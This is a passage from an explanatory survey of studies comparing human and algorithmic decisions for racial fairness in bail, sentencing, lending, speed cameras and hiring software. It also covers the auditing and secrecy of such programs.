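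A threshold chosen for one algorithm also can't be assumed to suit another, because scores from different algorithms, and often from different versions of the same one, are not comparable. A threshold of 0.85 may be strict in one release and lax in the next. An operator who installs an update and keeps the old threshold could bring back a gap between groups that earlier testing had removed.

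## Direct comparisons of human and machine decisions

Researchers have compared people and machines on the same task in courts, lending, traffic enforcement and hiring. These comparisons come closest to testing whether machines are more impartial than the people they replace, but in many of them researchers can't tell whether every decision was right. If a judge jails a defendant, for example, no one learns whether that person would have returned to court. Face recognition tests avoid this problem because the testers know who is in each photograph.

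### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts can record misconduct before trial only among defendants judges release. Banks see repayment only from people they lend to, and employers see work only from people they hire. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If a program would have released someone whom the judge jailed, no record shows which decision was right. The behavior of released defendants with similar files is a poor guide, because the judge may have reacted to something not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

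The missing outcomes also hide one kind of human error. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides* that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant fails to appear. Nobody can tell which jailed defendants would have returned to court, so judges have a reason to be too harsh.

Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can use the differences between lenient and strict judges to compare a program's decisions with human ones. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 miss court or commit a crime. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 12 of the 80 do the same. The program starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and selects the ten it rates as riskiest for jail. If six of those ten were among the 15, the program releases 80 defendants, as the strict judges do, but only nine of them miss court or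 commit a crime, compared with 12 for the strict judges. The comparison is fair because the courts recorded what all 90 people did after their release.

That method can only test a program that jails people whom lenient judges released. To evaluate a program that releases people whom judges jailed, researchers extend the trend across judges. If the misconduct rate among released defendants is 10% for judges who release 70%, 12% for those who release 80% and 14% for those who release 90%, extending the straight line gives a rate of 16% if everyone were released. The 20 people jailed by a judge who releases 80 of 100 would then include about 6.4 who would have offended or missed court (16 expected among all 100, minus 9.6 among the 80 released). This estimate assumes that the trend stays straight beyond the observed release rates.

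Researchers can avoid the problem altogether if the hidden outcome doesn't matter to the decision, as with the interest rate on a loan that someone other than the lender guarantees. They can also randomly assign people to have their cases decided by a human or a machine.

### Bail in New York City

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which trained a program on data from more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The program used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. In the simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk New York law then told judges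 to consider.

The racial make-up of the jailed group depended on which other requirements the researchers set for the program. The table compares policies that release as many people as the judges did.

| Who decides | Failures to appear | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | | 57% | 32% |
| Program, by risk alone | 25% fewer | 60% | 30% |
| Program, keeping the judges' racial mix | 25% fewer | 57% | 32% |
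| Program, equal release rates for every group | 23% fewer | 49% | 33% |

Replacing the judges with a ranking by risk would have slightly increased the Black share of the people in jail. Equal release rates removed the disparity with few additional missed court dates, but they require a different risk cut-off for each group, which is disparate treatment. A program can therefore reduce crime and racial disparity together only if somebody instructs it to do both. Later estimates from New York City indicate that a sophisticated bail algorithm trained without data on race still discriminated against Black defendants.

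Using the program instead to jail fewer people would greatly reduce the number of Black defendants jailed, although the disparity would remain. If judges jailed 1,000 people, about 570 would be Black. Cutting the total by 41.9% would leave 581, of whom about 350 would be Black even if their share rose to 60%.

These results come from a simulation that assumes everyone follows the program and that judges are trying to predict the same outcome as the program. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might care more about violent crime or racial inequity than about missed hearings. Such a judge would look like a bad predictor while pursuing a different goal.

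A separate New York study by Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

### When judges can override the program

In most courts, a program advises the judge, who makes the decision. Depending on the judge, this arrangement either corrects the program's errors or restores the judge's prejudices. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see a risk score and often overrule it. It compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, using the trend across judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

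On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The two groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference in performance probably came from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Such judges are less accurate and less fair than the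 algorithm, but a rule against overrides would also stop the more skilled judges from improving on its decisions.

A change in the advice given to judges can help one group more than another, as happened in Kentucky. The state's risk score adds up points for 12 facts, such as 7 for a pending case and 2 for having no verified local address. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges already saw the risk level before June 2011, when a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases were in those two categories, according to McKay, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32% of them.

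In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by studying a change in the advice that left the score the same. The recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to waive money bail for defendants near the cut-off. Judges also became more lenient towards people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose score gave the judge no new information. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

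In another version of the paper, Albright compared 119,427 cases with white defendants and 22,662 with Black defendants. The new advice raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. If every judge had followed the advice, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because a larger share of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

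The extra gap has two explanations. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as low for white defendants and as higher for Black ones. Albright's data mostly support the other, that judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the advice less often for everyone. Comparing defendants before the same judge shrank the gap by 75% and left it statistically insignificant. Black defendants gained less either way, but if the second explanation is right, the remedy is to get particular courts to follow the advice rather than to change how each judge sees race.

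Kentucky's judges ignored the advice so often that it freed few additional people. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. The share of defendants released rose by 4 percentage points, against the 37 that full compliance would have produced. (Release rose less than lenient bail because some defendants who owe money bail can pay it.)

### Judges with other goals

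Overriding a program can also protect a group. Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

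Judges departed from the risk scores partly because they did not want to imprison young defendants. Age strongly predicts reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. If judges had fully followed the scores, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

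The effect on racial gaps in sentencing was less clear. The scores had no measurable effect statewide, although a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants remains possible. The gap widened in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier simulations overestimated judges' mistakes, because a judge who spares a 19-year-old jail may know the risk and accept it. This objection is strongest in sentencing, where the law allows judges to consider blame as well as danger. It is weaker for bail in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. When judges there overrode the algorithm, the results were similar for defendants of different ages, so leniency towards the young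 cannot explain most of the judges' poor performance.

### Mortgages with the default risk removed

Lenders may legally charge riskier borrowers more, so a gap in interest rates between racial groups is, on its own, weak evidence of discrimination. Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace separated risk from race by studying mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that cover many American mortgages against default. The companies set their fee for the guarantee by the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers fall in the same fee category, the lender bears no credit risk that would justify charging one of them more.

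The published version of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage interest rates than other borrowers of equal risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. For mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at "FinTech" lenders, which take applications online and process them by algorithm, as at other lenders. FinTech lenders had smaller gaps on Federal Housing Administration loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on the agency's refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

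The estimates have changed between versions. In the 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues put the gap at 7.9 basis points for home purchase loans and 3.6 for refinancing, and the total cost at $765 million a year. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points add about $237 to the first year's interest on a $300,000 mortgage. An early version also reported that algorithms discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The published results for guaranteed mortgages do not support that figure, though people still quote it.

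Algorithms discriminated less than people in deciding who gets a loan. Bartlett and colleagues estimated in 2019 that lenders rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015 because of discrimination, but found no discrimination in approvals by FinTech lenders.

A lending algorithm can charge one group more than another even when no prejudice is involved. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may raise prices where lenders face little competition, or for borrowers who are less likely to compare offers. If Black and Latino borrowers are more likely to live in areas with little competition, a lender that maximizes profit will charge them more on average, even without using their race.

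### Pandemic loans to Black-owned firms

Automation had a clearer benefit in the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided loans to small American businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, but the government guaranteed the loans and set the interest rate, so lenders bore no credit risk and could not charge some borrowers more.

Sabrina Howell and colleagues examined millions of loans from the US Paycheck Protection Program, inferring most owners' race from their names and locations. FinTech lenders made about 17% of all the loans but about 54% of those to Black-owned firms. Black owners were more likely to use FinTech lenders in areas with more racial hostility, which suggests that some were trying to avoid biased loan officers or had already dealt with them.

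Comparing online lenders with banks cannot show that automation increased lending to Black-owned firms, because different firms may apply to each. Stronger evidence comes from banks that automated their own processing during the programme, whose lending to Black-owned firms rose afterwards. Howell and colleagues found that differences in application behaviour, existing bank relationships and fraud could not fully explain the results.

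Prejudice was only part of the explanation. Automation also made small loans worth processing and let banks serve places where they had no branch. Both changes help Black-owned firms because these firms tend to be smaller and farther from banks. However, John Griffin and colleagues found that loans with signs of misreporting were concentrated among FinTech lenders, so part of the gain in access may have come from faster, less thorough checks on all applicants.

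### Speed cameras and police stops

A speed camera applies the same rule to every passing car. In a 2024 study, Wenfei Xu and colleagues tested how much difference this makes in Chicago. They used location data to estimate the racial make-up of drivers on particular streets, then compared it with that of the people who received camera tickets and the people whom police stopped.

On streets where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of camera tickets and 70% of police stops. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as other drivers to get a camera ticket and 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by an officer. On streets where half the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for about half of the tickets and less than 20% of the stops.

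This is one of the few comparisons of people and machines that covers the same population on the same roads. But officers, unlike cameras, also stop cars for broken lights, expired plates or a suspicion about the driver, so part of the gap may reflect the range of offences that officers can pursue. Cameras don't record race, so the researchers had to infer it from neighbourhood data.

Cameras can treat drivers on each street equally and still ticket residents of some neighbourhoods more than others. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. The busiest cameras tended to stand on wide, four-lane roads, which encourage speeding and are more common in some Black neighbourhoods. Xu and colleagues studied which of the drivers passing a camera got tickets, whereas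 ProPublica compared ticket rates between neighbourhoods.

A flat fine also takes a larger share of income from poorer drivers. A $100 ticket is 0.5% of a $20,000 annual income and 0.1% of a $100,000 one, and late penalties fall on people who cannot pay at once. But removing the cameras might not help those neighbourhoods. Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun at the University of Illinois Chicago estimated that the cameras reduced crashes causing death or severe injury by about 15%. A city could keep that benefit and reduce the burden by narrowing the roads or linking fines to income.

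### Screening that takes chances on unfamiliar applicants

Employers have selective labels of their own. A firm that has rarely interviewed graduates of a particular college has little evidence about them, and a program trained on its records will tend to choose the kinds of people it has hired before. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman built a program that deliberately tries some of the others. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of success:

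score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose a familiar type of applicant has a predicted chance of 30% and a bonus of 2 points, while an unfamiliar type has a predicted chance of 25% and a bonus of 10. An ordinary program compares only the predictions and interviews the first applicant, while the exploring program adds the bonuses and interviews the second, who scores 35 to the first's 32. If unfamiliar applicants do badly, their predicted chance and bonus both fall, and the program stops choosing them.

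The researchers tested both kinds of program on applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. About 10% of the applicants its recruiters chose to interview were Black or Hispanic. The exploring program would have more than doubled that share, while ordinary programs would have cut it to 5% or less. Both kinds chose people more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose.

This was a simulation on past applications, and "success" meant that the company's own interviewers approved of the candidate, so any bias in those interviews would remain in the program. The main version could also use applicants' race and sex, which an employer might have trouble defending in court. Still, the result shows that of two programs trained on the same records, one can increase diversity while the other reduces it, depending on whether the designers have the program avoid applicants it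 has little evidence about or select some of them to learn more.

### AI interviewers

In a field experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. People made all the hiring decisions. Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to be offered a job than those assigned to a recruiter, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. Reports of sex discrimination by the interviewer were almost 50% lower with the AI, though few applicants in either group reported any. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

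In another experiment in 2025, Ada Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job either to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with an AI video interview. Human interviewers who did not know which route each applicant had taken then assessed those who got through. About 53% of those from the AI route passed, compared with 29% of those from résumé screening. But the AI route tended to select younger people with less experience than résumé screening did.

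Both experiments gave applicants more chance to show what they could do than a résumé does, and every applicant in the AI group faced a similar interviewer. Neither tested how the machines would have judged people without a human making the final decision. A 2023 study of recruitment for technology jobs by Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci came closer to testing this. Evaluators working without AI scores rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators could see each applicant's score. More women completed their applications when they knew an AI would assess them.

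### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of hiring software in use, found worse results. It used records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and appetite for risk. For each employer, pymetrics trains a program to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in pymetrics' database. The program then recommends applicants who play like the employees. On average it turned down 41.8% of applications, and a human was unlikely to look at those again.

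Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second figure is 90% of the first, so the vendor passed the "80% rule" for disparate impact. But American guidance applies the rule to each job. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group in those jobs, it would have recommended about 41,000 more applications.

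An average across jobs can hide a disparity in one job if a gap in the opposite direction in another job offsets it. Suppose a warehouse job and a finance job each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. The software recommends 60% of white applicants for each job, but 75% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 40% for the finance job. Across the two jobs, it recommends 57.5% of Black applicants, which is 96% of the white rate. In finance alone, the Black rate is 67% of the white rate.

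Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, states that the tools "increase racial bias". The data cannot show an increase, because nobody measured how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants. The data do show disparate impact in particular jobs, but not that it was illegal, since Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the tools' games predict good work or whether a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. Race was also missing for about 60% of applicants.

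### The same people rejected again

Sharing a vendor can also lead several employers to reject the same applicant. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other employers. In rare cases, two employers used the same program, so an applicant who failed at one would automatically fail at the other.

Of the people who applied to four positions, the software turned down 10% for all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% for all ten. If each decision were independent and every position had the average rejection rate, those figures would be

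0.418⁴ ≈ 3.1% and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.016%.

Rejection rates differ between positions, but after accounting for this, the researchers still found far more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

To see whether these people had simply chosen the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its programs on 939 sampled applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants choosing among plausible jobs would have to apply to 25 to cut their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the programs' decisions were independent, 10 applications would be enough.

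For a human comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. This evidence is weaker than it appears because Kline's team designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, so human recruiters had little reason to agree about which applicants were bad. Real applicants differ in ability, and many separate recruiters might all reject the weakest ones. The comparison also had to treat different résumés as the same person if they shared a name and other traits, and some of the 108 companies probably used screening software themselves.

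A more basic objection is that software doesn't reduce the number of jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person. Ten people end up jobless whether the firms share one ranking or use 90 different ones. The objection is correct about the total, but a shared ranking can affect who is jobless over time. Someone rejected by every firm this year may do better next year if the firms rank candidates separately, whereas under a shared ranking the same ten could come last in every round, and a flaw in the ranking would never average out. The paper also accepts that the problem would be especially serious if a shared algorithm made members of one race or sex more likely to be rejected everywhere.

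### Where the gains and losses came from

The clearest gains in fairness came where machines took over routine steps in which a person could treat people differently for no good reason. Speed cameras removed the choice of which speeding drivers to pull over, and automated lending removed the choice of whose paperwork to process first. Neither task required predicting what anyone would do years later, so misleading historical data had little effect on the result.

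Removing a person from the decision helped less when the organisation profited from treating people differently. This is the best explanation for why automation widened access to pandemic loans, whose price the government had fixed, but did not remove the gap in mortgage rates, where lenders could still profit from charging people differently. Discretion also has some value, as the most skilled bail judges and the Virginia judges who spared young offenders showed, so removing it has drawbacks that a measure of racial disparity alone would not show.

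The losses in hiring came from treating past choices as the standard. pymetrics compared applicants with a firm's existing staff, and the ordinary résumé programs learned from candidates recruiters had already chosen. The exploring program had the same biased target but treated people about whom the records contained little differently, and it selected more Black and Hispanic applicants, so the target is only part of the problem. When many employers use the same vendor, they all apply whatever pattern its program has learned, which removes the chance that a second recruiter will see an applicant differently.

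### Whether software is easier to repair than people

Mullainathan responds to such findings by arguing that bias is easier to find and correct in a program than in a person. The hiring study supports the claim that it is easier to find. The researchers could give the same 939 people to 495 programs and get the exact decision each program would have made. A recruiter asked to judge the same applicant twice would remember the first time, and Kline's team needed tens of thousands of invented applicants to measure the behaviour of companies, not individual recruiters.

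Changing software is also quick. In Kentucky, the legislature chose a cut-off of 14 for bail advice, and judges became more lenient within weeks. Albright notes that with a cut-off of 2, the same score would have produced advice to be stricter. Whoever controls the setting can just as easily use it to do harm. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which US immigration officers released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release.

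Several things can go wrong between finding a fault and repairing it. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each program before using it, and its own researchers had published an audit that found no problem because it pooled all the jobs. The program's owner must also want to repair it. The manufacturer of the biased health algorithm helped to correct it, but British police forces lobbied to keep face recognition software they knew to be biased. Even a good repair may affect people unequally if the program's users are free to ignore its advice, as they were in Kentucky.

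People are sometimes easier to change than the argument assumes. Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that racial bias in foul calls by professional basketball referees disappeared after newspapers reported in 2007 on an earlier study of it. Every call is on the public record, which suggests that part of software's advantage comes from the records it leaves. Courts and employers could keep better records of human decisions too. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching weaker judges to consider the facts that the best judges use, but nobody has yet tested this.

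### What secrecy prevents

Outsiders can audit a program only as far as its owner allows. Anyone can add up a Kentucky defendant's points by hand, but the formula behind COMPAS, the commercial risk score, is a trade secret. Bommasani and colleagues got their data because pymetrics agreed to provide it. The agreement stopped the company from editing or vetoing the research, but it required the researchers to keep company information confidential and ended their access in December 2025. They know of no practical way to get similar data from other vendors, so their results may not apply to software that reads résumés or scores videos.

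In 2021, New York City tried to force disclosure by passing Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. But employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, and many have published nothing. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors merge data from several employers. Merging data this way hid the gaps at pymetrics, so an audit could comply with the law and still miss similar ones.

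Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage vendors from voluntarily sharing data or recording applicants' race, since companies that do neither attract less criticism. They recommend measuring each position separately and ask legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right of access, as the European Union has done for the largest online platforms. Without such a right, rejected applicants are hardly more likely to learn why a program turned them down than why a recruiter did.
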